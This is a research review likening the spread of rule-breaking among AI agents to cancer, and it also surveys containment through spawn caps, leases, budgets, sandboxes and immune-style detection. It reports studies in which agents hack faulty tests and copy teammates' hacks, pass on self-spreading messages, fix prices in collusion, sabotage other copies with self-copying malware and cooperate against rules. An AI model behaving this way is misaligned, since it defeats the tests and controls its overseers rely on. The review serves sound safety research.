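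Another objection to the cancer comparison is that it may understate the risk. A tumour cell can't work out how to evade the immune system, so its lineage has to wait for a useful mutation, and most mutations are useless. As a commenter on *Persona Parasitology* pointed out, an AI could model its readers and write a more persuasive message directly. The post's author replied that much of the improvement would probably still come from selection, as it has in human culture, where people kept useful cooking methods for generations without knowing why they worked. But a subagent that could plan its own spread wouldn't need a large population or many generations, so cancer would be a poor guide to how quickly it could become dangerous.

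## How rule-breaking spreads among AI agents

AI agents can pick up rule-breaking from one another without any of them planning to spread it. Several experiments in 2026 measured how easily this happens. They also test the comparison with cancer, which holds only if agents differ, their successors inherit the difference, and the difference benefits the agent that has it but harms the group.

### Copying a teammate

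*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid wrote down the design and main analysis of each experiment before running it. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and required any agent that couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent broke the rules if it made the faulty test pass. Vaid calls this reward hacking "cheating", but "rule-breaking" is more accurate because an agent that passed got only the label "accepted".

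Seven per cent of agents broke the rule when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted reward hack, 94 per cent broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between those two figures probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a teammate's hack. Teammates chose whether to hack, so hacks would have appeared more often on problems where hacking was easy. The next agent faced the same problem, so it may have hacked partly because doing so was easy. A later experiment avoided this bias by controlling how many accepted hacks each agent saw.

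| Model | No accepted hack in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single hack still made a large difference to every model in the table. But GPT-5.6 Luna often broke the rule without seeing one, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that saw no hack, 30 of 68 broke the rule when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

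Agents might copy a hack because they learn a method from it or because its label marks it as approved. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but most agents still copied the hack. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 hacks, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that then saw these hacks broke the rule. Vaid concludes that rejecting a hack offers little protection. The result is hard to interpret, however, because the same model broke the rule 6 to 44 per cent of the time when it saw no hack, depending on the instructions.

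Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never broke the rule. When it could see an accepted hack, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite ranking of the two companies with other versions of their models. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced a teammate's kind of hack in up to 85 per cent of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1 per cent. However, when GPT-5.5 could retry tasks it had failed, it hacked a quarter or more of them in some conditions. A model that resists hacking in one setting may therefore not do so in another.

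Warnings from honest teammates also reduced rule-breaking, mainly before the system had accepted a hack. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of Vaid's agents broke the rule when the hack in the record was unlabelled, and 82 per cent did when it was labelled "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code, unlabelled, from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent broke the rule every round and 64 others always submitted honest code. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of rule-breakers rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12 per cent.

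The planted agent can't have caused all of the rule-breaking. It had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the 191 agents free to choose, yet 11 per cent broke the rule in the first round after its hack. Most of the early hacks must have started independently, much as many mutant clones arise separately in one tissue. Seeing honest work fail may have contributed. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents broke the rule after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, while none did when the record was empty.

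Rule-breaking also depended on the task. A third of the agents in the networks worked on a second problem, and none of these 3,055 agents broke the rule.

These experiments meet the requirement that members differ, because agents with the same weights behaved differently as a result of what they had read. This counts against the sceptics' expectation that copies of one model will share their failures. The group also suffers if it relies on code that passes a test without solving the problem, but the agent that wrote such code gained no advantage over its teammates.

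### Whether successors inherit the habit

An agent that copies a teammate hasn't inherited anything the way a daughter cell does. Vaid tested something closer to inheritance by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted hack on the first problem broke the rule on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. This shows that the habit lasts within one agent, whose context still contains the first problem.

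Little of the habit carried over to new agents. Among new agents given only their predecessor's written notes, 39 per cent broke the rule when the predecessor had been exposed, again compared with 32 per cent. With 168 agents in each group, a gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it is less than a fifth of the 38-point effect seen within one conversation. In the previous section's model, rogue subagents took over only when more than about half of successors inherited their predecessor's behaviour.

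Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so the networks don't show whether a habit of rule-breaking carries over from one problem to another. The absence of rule-breaking on the second problem shows only that some tasks don't encourage it.

Teammates may influence an agent more than its own past does. When the record showed an accepted hack as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when the same hack was shown as a teammate's work. Driver mutations, by contrast, pass from a cell to its descendants rather than to neighboring cells.

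Reward hacking seems to spread better through code than through notes. Hu and colleagues trained two small models in a way that made reward hacking common, then showed an honest agent several of these models' passing solutions to other problems. That agent's passing solutions became the examples for the next agent, and so on down a chain, while the original hacker took no further part. When the chain worked on a full range of problems, honest solutions generally replaced the hacks. On problems that an honest agent solved no more than half the time, hacks persisted in several chains and became more common in some.

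A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose each agent sees $k$ examples and a small share $x$ of all passing solutions are hacks. The chance that one of the $k$ examples is a hack is then about $kx$. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an agent produces a hack after seeing one, and $u$ the chance that it solves a problem honestly after seeing none. Among the next agent's passing solutions, the ratio of hacks to honest work is about $kx\theta$ to $u$, so each step multiplies the share of hacks by

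$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Hacks spread if $R$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, just as an infection spreads only if each case causes more than one other. With five examples per agent, $R$ takes these values:

| Chance of copying a hack ($\theta$) | Honest success rate ($u$) 90% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 15% | 0.83 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

Skilled agents can limit reward hacking without detecting it, because their honest solutions fill most of the places among the examples. Competitive clones in the mouse oesophagus similarly displace early tumours without recognising them as tumours.

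The formula assumes that agents hack only after seeing a hack, which was clearly false of Vaid's agents. If new hacks keep arising, hacking will persist at a low level even when $R$ is below 1. For example, if $R$ is 0.5 and new hacks make up 1 per cent of solutions at every step, the total share of hacks would settle at about 2 per cent.

In chains of agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, comments defending one kind of hack also became more common and more persuasive further along the chain. When Hu and colleagues showed another model, Qwen3-235B, code from the sixth agent in such a chain, it hacked 65 to 83 per cent of the tasks it had first failed, compared with 9 to 16 per cent when it saw the original hacker's code.

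This looks like adaptation, since more persuasive versions get copied more often, but repeated rewriting alone might have had the same effect. Comparing these comments with those on honest code passed down a similar chain would help tell the two explanations apart.

These chains meet the inheritance requirement only loosely, because each agent learned from the previous agent's work rather than descending from that agent. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that broke the rule wrote its own code, so a method can spread without agents copying any text.

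### Whether rule-breakers gain an advantage

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues provides the advantage that Vaid's lacked. A coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four programming agents, one of which was a reward hacker. The coordinator had to get tasks solved correctly at low cost. It could see each agent's earlier solutions, how often they had passed the tests, and the agent's size and running cost.

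Several models acting as coordinator chose the reward hacker more often than they chose an honest version of the same model that replaced it. They did this even when they had no information on size and cost. Coordinators could favour the agent that used the hack without adopting the hack themselves.

This agent is a cheater if more assignments count as a larger share of the group's resources. It broke a shared rule and gained work at its teammates' expense, while the group received solutions that only appeared to work. The agents differed because of their training, so the difference was in their weights. A group that mixes models can therefore contain more durable variation than a group of identical copies.

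However, the extra work didn't produce more agents like the cheater. Hu and colleagues point out that it could still have a similar effect if the group shares its code, because an agent with more assignments supplies more of the examples that others learn from. They tested the two halves of this loop separately, so its strength in practice is unknown.

A group with enough honest members may also break the loop. When an agent combined four teammates' solutions into one, almost no reward hacks survived if at least one honest teammate had passed the tests, but some did if none had.

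### Ideas that spread through messages

A reward hack helps an agent pass a test. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread without this kind of benefit. They wrote messages that urged agents to adopt a belief or carry out an action, and to pass the message on. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans.

In one setup, an agent that already held the idea exchanged messages with a fresh agent. The researchers then erased the agents' contexts but kept their files. The idea could reach a third agent only if the second had written it down and acted on the note when it next started up.

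The researchers used artificial selection to find messages that could survive this. A language model produced variations, and the researchers kept those that spread best. Some of these messages spread through chains of ten meetings. When a message asked for an action, the most successful versions were passed on in about half of an infected agent's meetings. At that rate, a message would keep spreading if each infected agent met more than two others.

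How often the message spread depended heavily on where agents stored it. Agents that put it in a file that loads automatically infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for agents that put it elsewhere. Agents in the second group often overlooked the message when they restarted. This may also help explain why handover notes had so little effect in Vaid's experiment, though the two set-ups differ in many ways.

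Ideas often changed as they spread. One message about AI rights gradually lost its position on rights but kept the request that each agent recognise the next and pass the practice on. Other messages spread just as well after losing most of their original belief. This supports the argument in *Persona Parasitology* that a belief or character can be a symptom of the text that spreads it.

Spread was not inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the action messages, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Agents without a task were more vulnerable, partly because agents with a task were distracted by it and didn't pass the message on. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

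The messages also failed to spread in a simulated social network, where they had to compete with unrelated posts. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such ideas but no great success.

When an idea did spread, it could harm the group. In a team of six programming agents, some dropped their assigned work to pursue the idea. Agents that had adopted an idea also often discussed converting or shutting out teammates that hadn't, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

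Agents in these experiments differed, and the differences spread from one agent to another, sometimes harming the group. But the spread benefited only the message, not the agents carrying it, so it was closer to infection than to cheating. If infected agents had shut out the others and taken their resources, they would have benefited too, but the study measured how often they discussed doing this, not how often they succeeded.

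### Groups of agents that act alike

Some groups fail because their members are too similar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents chose the same title for their first story, although nobody had suggested a subject.

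Similar choices can do serious damage when resources are limited. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

The group clearly suffered, but it contained no cheater. Every agent did much the same thing, so none gained a lasting advantage over the others, and selection had no differences to act on. The sceptics' description of a shared defect fits this case well. In tissues, normal cells can restrain abnormal neighbours, but the queue had no normal agents to restrain the rest.

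Agents can also go wrong together because they share an environment. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes misbehaviour that passes between agents from misbehaviour that many agents pick up from one source, such as a widely used website or a company's shared code. A single bad file could affect thousands of agents that never communicate. This might look like contagion, but removing the first agent to misbehave would not stop it.

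Agents may also cooperate where they should compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices through a public list. In a real market, customers would pay higher prices as a result.

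Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated against the rules, and some risked their own chance of success to help the others. An agent that gives up its own success for its group is the opposite of a cheater within that group. It behaves more like a healthy cell that dies when required, except that the group it helps is breaking rules people set for all its members.

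Anderson argues that selection could make such groups more dangerous. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help, so they have more reason to recruit others. If people shut down the groups they find, the most persistent and best hidden will remain. This selection between groups would need many groups, some of which survive or pass on their goals. Anderson describes the evidence so far as mixed and the argument about goals changing within a group as more speculative.

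### Copies with conflicting instructions

Copies of one model can also come into conflict. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, in some cases with malware that copied itself.

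Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent forced the others out or never reached a settlement. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful.

This is strong evidence that agents with identical weights can still have conflicting interests. A small difference in instructions was enough to set the copies against one another. The winner gained control of the program, and the work suffered while they fought.

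It is less clear that any of the three agents was a cheater. Nobody had set them up as a group or given them a shared goal, and each was trying to do what it had been told. The conflict resembles a fight between separate organisms more than a breakdown within one. The winning agent also left no successors with the same instructions, so there was no inheritance. The self-copying software could have spread further, but a program that an agent writes is not a copy of the agent.

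### Agents designed to copy and mutate

In all these experiments, people created the agents, and behaviour spread among them without the agents multiplying. In a recent simulation, agents instead reproduce as tumour cells do, an approach called "oncomorphic", meaning cancer-inspired. The agents are simulated neural networks that learn to sort data into categories, not language models. They copy themselves, sometimes with changes to their structure, move between tasks and draw on a limited shared reserve of resources. Each agent trains only on its current task.

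Stronger selection made the surviving agents more accurate at their own tasks and, even without further training, better at the other tasks. Varied populations did best with little mutation, while populations that started as copies of one large network benefited from the variety it added. Over time, a few successful designs became dominant.

These agents differ, pass on their differences and multiply at others' expense, so they fully meet three of the requirements. They don't meet the remaining one, which is harm to the group. Better performance helped an agent's line survive, so selection between agents improved the population's work. The closest thing to cheating came when agents drew more from the reserve or copied themselves more often. This changed which agents had support but hardly affected accuracy. Selection among agents can therefore occur without producing anything like a cancer.

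*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a still simpler system, a grid of 40,000 agents with 44 parameters each. The agents copy themselves and mutate for 1,000 generations. The experiment tested whether this alone can produce structured diversity, so it concerns variation and inheritance more than advantage or harm.

Moreddu and Levin earlier suggested that computing systems could use the kind of rapid mutation and selection seen in tumours. They warned that unchecked mutation could make such a system unstable, and proposed checkpoints that erase harmful changes.

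*Hyperagents* (2026) brings this kind of reproduction closer to the agents that people use for work. The system keeps an archive of agents and their test scores, and picks parents from it, favouring those with higher average scores. Each parent produces a modified version of itself, which the system tests and adds to the archive if it works. Agents in this system have real lineages, and a change that raises an agent's score also raises its chance of having successors.

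If such a change raised the score through reward hacking, the agent's successors would inherit it and the system would favour them. That lineage would then meet all four requirements if the hack also made the agents' real work worse. The oncomorphic agents avoided this because their success depended on doing the task well. In a system like *Hyperagents*, whether agents avoid it depends on how well the tests measure the work.

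## Limits on copying, lifespan and resources in cells and AI agents

Better tests would mean that a lineage of agents gains less from reward hacking. A system can also limit how much each agent copies itself, how long it runs and what resources it uses, whatever the agent is doing. Healthy cells have similar limits, but these depend on the cell's own genes, so a mutation can remove them. The program that runs an agent can keep the limits outside the agent, which is the biggest difference between the two sets of defences.

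### Caps on spawning

Cells limit division by waiting for growth signals, stopping when crowded and losing a little of their telomeres each time they divide. Programs that run AI agents rely mostly on two limits, one on how many subagents can run at once and one on how many layers of delegation can separate a subagent from the main agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and OpenAI's *Subagents* give the default limits for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Defaults are also published for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

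| Program | Layers of subagents | Subagents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 6 threads |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 for each agent that starts them |

A cap on layers limits the number of generations, as telomeres do, but by itself still allows very large groups. If every agent can have $b$ active children and there are $d$ layers, the group can reach $b+b^2+\dots+b^d$ subagents. OpenClaw's defaults allow 3,905 unless another limit applies first, while two layers would allow only 30. A cap on the whole session works more like crowding in a tissue, and it holds however many layers there are.

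Claude Code generally withholds the tool that starts subagents from agents at the deepest layer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, reports that Codex does the same. Unlike a cancer cell, which can turn telomerase back on, a subagent can't restore the withheld tool through anything in its context. Claude Code's limits have gaps. It doesn't cap the total number of subagents in a session, so the main agent can keep starting new ones as old ones finish. Resuming a finished subagent also skips the check on how many are running, which can push the number above 20.

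*LCM* (2026) describes a system with no cap on layers of delegation. A subagent that delegates must state which part of its work it is handing over and which part it will keep. The task therefore shrinks at every layer, much as telomeres shorten with each cell division, until nothing is left to delegate. The system's evaluation found no runaway delegation. But the rule depends on subagents describing their work accurately, and it exempts those that split a task into parallel pieces, so it doesn't limit how many subagents can work in parallel.

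Experiments often impose caps from the start. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) limited every multi-agent method it tested to one layer and four agents to prevent unbounded growth, so its results can't show what would have happened without those caps.

### How lineages that die out can still add up

Suppose bugs and bad inputs produce 10 new unwanted copies in every generation, and each copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors before something stops it. If there are $n_t$ copies in one generation, the next has

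$$n_{t+1}=10+0.5\,n_t$$

The number no longer changes once it reaches $10/(1-0.5)=20$. Adding up one lineage, which has $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$ members on average, leads to the same result. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) uses the general form of this sum, $1/(1-R)$, where $R$ is the average number of successors.

If the source grows by 10 per cent each generation, the total keeps growing too, although every lineage still dies out.

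| Generation | Copies with a steady source | Copies with a growing source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 | 26 |
| 10 | 20 | 43 |
| 25 | 20 | 181 |

The total number of rogue copies could rise at a company that runs more agents every month, even if none of its defences weakened. Similarly, the cheek swabs showed the total share of mutant cells rising with age while the largest clones barely grew. If the company removed the source, 20 copies would fall to fewer than one within five generations. With a steady source, reducing $R$ matters most when it is close to 1. The total settles at 100 copies when $R$ is 0.9 and at 1,000 when it is 0.99, and it grows without limit when $R$ is above 1.

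Wang argues that the important number is how many successors can cause serious harm, not how many there are. A sandboxed subagent uses computing power but can't cause the harms that outside controls make impossible. If an agent starts eight sandboxed subagents and each has a 5 per cent chance of receiving authority to act in the outside world, $R$ for authority is 0.4. If all eight receive it, $R$ is 8.

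When $R$ is below 1 and each agent with authority has a small chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that any agent in the lineage causes one is about $p/(1-R)$. When $R$ is above 1, making agents more reliable can't reduce the risk below a certain floor, because some lineages never die out and eventually cause a catastrophe. These results come from a mathematical model that assumes unlimited generations and independent failures. Capping the number of generations would remove that floor, but there would still be a minimum risk if all the copies shared a defect.

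Codex comes closer to the arrangement Wang warns against. By default, its subagents get the parent's current permissions, including any the user has granted during the session. But Codex allows only one layer of subagents, so they can't pass those permissions on to subagents of their own.

### Expiry and apoptotic computing

Damaged cells can kill themselves through apoptosis, and some healthy cells will do so unless other cells keep them alive. Banu notes, for example, that many neurons depend on a steady supply of nerve growth factor. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey (2004) considered a similar property for software agents, as part of a project called apoptotic computing that began in 2002. One proposed use was in NASA's plans for swarms of small spacecraft. If a craft malfunctioned and couldn't repair itself, the craft in charge would stop sending it a signal to stay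 alive.

Sterritt later distinguished two versions of the idea. In the weak version, an agent shuts down when ordered to. In the strong version, it shuts down unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Sterritt thought only the strong version was really safe, because an order might never arrive and an adaptive robot could learn to ignore it. But anyone who blocks the permission signal can shut down healthy agents.

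Engineers now limit how long agents' permissions last by granting them as leases that lapse unless someone renews them. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an extra permission lasts up to 60 minutes if it only allows reading data and up to 20 minutes if it allows writing. The service that issued the permission then withdraws it, whether or not the agent cooperates. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a rule that a subagent's permission can't outlast its parent agent's. Keeping a permission for a long time requires repeated renewals, which leave a record.

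*Nexus* (2026) tested a five-second lease on a route, the directory entry through which other programs find a service. In ten trials with renewal every two seconds, the route was present in all 240 checks. In ten trials without renewal, it disappeared after 5.0 to 5.3 seconds and was present in 100 of 240 checks. Expiry removed only the directory entry, so the program providing the service could have kept running.

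A time limit can end the agent itself. When Codex processes a batch of similar jobs, each subagent has 30 minutes by default. A subagent in Google's Gemini CLI gets one last turn to report when its time runs out, according to *Inside the Scaffold*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that choosing a time limit is difficult because a permission may outlast its task or expire partway through.

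Fixed deadlines resemble the turnover of the gut lining, where cells die within days whether or not they are damaged. Banu describes a monitor that ends an agent whose measured activity falls too low before it finishes its task, which is closer to the p53 response. The monitor may first give the agent a new prompt. This should catch a stuck agent, but it could miss a rogue subagent that, like a cancer cell, is active but doing the wrong thing.

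Stopping an agent also differs from apoptosis because it can be reversed. A cell that has broken into fragments can't come back, but Claude Code can resume a finished subagent with its full history, even one that stopped because it reached its turn limit. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that clear their context and start afresh while keeping their identity and saved files. To end a lineage of agents, a system would have to stop them and also delete the history and notes that a successor could inherit.

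### Budgets

The body doesn't give each cell a fixed allowance of resources. When cells run short of oxygen, they signal for more blood vessels, and some tumours send that signal even when they have plenty of oxygen. AI agents in a group can instead each have a budget, measured in money or in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a coordinating agent can't give its subagents budgets that add up to more than its own, and an outside monitor halts any agent that exceeds its budget.

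In one test, a pair of agents worked on 70 programming problems, one writing code and the other reviewing it. With a limited budget, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 without the limit. It solved 53 per cent of the problems with the limit and 60 per cent without, a difference that could be chance or a real loss. The limited pair also received updates on its remaining budget and had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the test can't show how much of the saving came from the budget itself.

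In a second test, on 50 research topics, the subagents' budgets never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor checks token use between actions, and the count for a model call is available only after the call ends.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 incidents in which agents overspent, including one in which a user reported losing about $2,150. Khan also reproduced a fault that occurs when subagents share a budget. Three subagents had 60 units between them, and each needed 23. All three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials, but never when subagents had to reserve units before spending them, one subagent at a time. The trials were almost identical, so they show how the fault works but not how common it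 is.

Limiting the number of turns didn't prevent overspending either. Three popular agent frameworks with such limits exceeded a spending cap in every trial, since even a few turns can use a lot of tokens.

Khan's software lets a program split a budget or hand it over, but not copy it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) extends this idea to agents on separate machines that may lose contact. An agent that copied itself would then have to divide its budget among the copies, so copying wouldn't increase its lineage's total budget. Tumours have no such restriction, because each new cell can draw on the blood supply.

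A budget protects only the resource it measures. A token limit might have done little for Anthropic's flooded job queue, because the scarce resource there was the capacity to run jobs.

### Separate workspaces

A crypt confines a mutant clone to a handful of stem cells, and separate workspaces can similarly confine a subagent's mistakes. According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context and can also have a worktree, its own copy of the project's files. Claude Code blocks commands that would run in the main copy or redirect git there (git is the program that tracks changes). It also blocks a command if it can't verify that git will stay inside the worktree. For commands in PowerShell, one of the command languages it supports, it checks only where they run. The separation is stricter in one respect in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), where parallel subagents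 share no memory and can't message one another.

Isolation might also stop rule-breaking from spreading, since Vaid's agents broke the rule far less often when working alone than after seeing a teammate's accepted hack. But warnings from honest agents reduced rule-breaking, and a fully isolated subagent would never see them. Tissues have a similar trade-off, because normal cells can squeeze out or displace a mutant only if they are next to it.

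Cells that leave the top of a crypt are lost in the gut, but a subagent produces work for other agents to use. Its code goes back into the shared project, and its report enters the parent's context. A separate workspace can therefore keep bad work from spreading only until another agent or a person accepts it.

### Limits inside and outside the agent

When a cell loses p53, its descendants lack it too. A subagent can't pass on freedom from a cap in the same way if the cap is outside its control. But if an agent can edit the settings file that contains its cap, one edit could have the same effect as a mutation.

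Many agents also have a limit that depends on what the model writes. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks determine when an agent stops. In some, the surrounding program stops the agent, for example after a set number of turns. In others, the agent stops when the model gives an answer without asking to use another tool. A misleading context could keep such an agent running indefinitely unless the program also sets a maximum.

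Developers sometimes leave that maximum out. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults across 47 projects that could make an agent repeat itself endlessly. None had an effective limit, and in 26 the model's output controlled whether the agent stopped. In one of Nvidia's assistants, when the model returned an empty answer, the program asked it for "a real output" and tried again, with no limit on attempts. A limit also has to cover the part that repeats, since capping the turns within each attempt doesn't cap the number of attempts.

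A missing limit of this kind affects every agent the program runs, just as an inherited *TP53* fault affects every cell in the body. Ordinary cells lose their limits one lineage at a time, and a lineage usually has to lose several before it becomes a cancer. Designers could get similar protection by combining caps, deadlines and budgets that don't all depend on the same piece of code.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In a third of them, an agent or check detected the fault, but the response never removed the faulty information the group was working from. In one part of the data, the surrounding program ended nearly half of the runs.

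Outside limits on an agent also depend on who controls the computers it runs on. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that controls move beyond an organisation's reach as its agents deal with agents from elsewhere. The failures they consider include populations of agents that replicate or take over shared infrastructure. If a subagent copied itself onto another organisation's computers, its original caps, deadline and budget would no longer apply, and the copy would be limited only if that organisation imposed limits of its own.

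## Detection and policing by other cells and other agents

Caps, deadlines and budgets apply to every agent, whether or not it has misbehaved. Other defences need a member of the group to notice that another has gone wrong and act on it, as killer T cells do in the body and workers do in a beehive. Computer scientists have borrowed the immune system's way of recognising threats since the 1990s, but this approach works best against threats from outside, and a cheater starts as a member of the group.

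### Turning self and non-self into an algorithm

The body makes T cells with partly random receptors and keeps mainly those that ignore healthy cells, so it doesn't need a list of every possible germ. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues adapted this process to detect changes to computer files. A program generates random strings, discards any that match the file, and keeps the rest as detectors. It then regularly compares the file with the detectors, and a match means that the file has changed.

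One of their examples protects a 16-bit file, which the program cuts into four pieces: 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. Two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. Suppose the program generates 1000, 1100 and 1101. It discards the first two because both end in 00, as 0000 does. It keeps 1101 as a detector because it doesn't match any of the pieces. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0101, the last three digits of the new piece match the detector's, and the program raises an alarm.

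Of the 16 possible strings, 12 are not in the file, and the only detector this file allows, 1101, misses four of them. One is 1000, which starts like one string in the file, 1011, and ends like another, 0000. Any detector that matched it would also match the file. Forrest and colleagues recognised that their method couldn't detect a virus built from pieces of the program it infects. A mutant cell is close to this case, since nearly everything in it is also in healthy cells. The method also misses deletions, much as T cells miss a tumour cell that has lost its HLA proteins.

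Forrest and colleagues mostly used 32-bit strings and counted two as matching if they agreed in eight neighbouring positions. Each detector has about a 5 per cent chance of matching a random change, so 46 detectors catch about 90 per cent of such changes. The number of detectors needed doesn't grow with the size of the file, but the work of finding them does. The program had to try about 70 random strings to protect 8 pieces of a file, and about 35,000 to protect 128. Real viruses were easier to catch because they change more of a file. In tests with one virus, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials.

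The method needs a file that stays the same. If a legitimate update had changed 0011 to 0101, the detector would have raised the same alarm. *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (Hofmeyr, 1999) extended the approach to network intrusions, and researchers are still producing new variants. AI agents are a harder case because an agent may write code one hour and answer email the next. Detectors built from last week's behaviour could mistake a new assignment for an attack.

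### A proposed immune system for AI agents

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a much fuller version for AI agents, with six layers. The lowest uses hardware to prove an agent's identity, and the next isolates risky operations before the model reasons about them. Above these, fixed rules catch known attacks and an adaptive layer creates "vaccines" against new ones. The top two layers check dealings between agents and share vaccines across the group. A vaccine can be a rule or a small adjustment to the model. Before agents use one, a "thymus simulator" tests it on harmless behaviour and rejects it if it blocks more than a set limit, typically 1 to 5 per cent.

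Nobody has tested this design as a whole. Shen and colleagues say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on how often vaccines block harmless behaviour, how quickly they work or how soon attacks escape them. Their equations for how infections and vaccines spread come from epidemiology and contain no measured values. There is evidence for the attacks, which other researchers have demonstrated, and for familiar tools such as sandboxes.

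Their best argument is that a check at the boundary can detect which tool an agent uses but not why. That is a good reason to examine an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the defence has to be inside the agent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that distributes vaccines to every agent could also distribute a faulty one.

Banu suggests distinguishing self from non-self more simply, by labelling each piece of text with its origin before the model reads it. A user's message then can't gain the authority of a system instruction through its wording. Labelling works even when normal behaviour keeps changing, but it helps less against a rogue subagent, whose messages would have a genuine label.

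### Teams with a faulty member

A group may tolerate a bad member without identifying it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical systems, where one agent oversees others that confer with each other. It fell by 10.5 per cent in flat systems, where agents confer as equals, and by 23.7 per cent in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next.

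Only two systems represented each structure, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. A newer test produced a very different ranking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams more than 29,000 times and disrupted messages between agents, for example by dropping or corrupting them. Flat teams still succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent each for linear and hierarchical teams.

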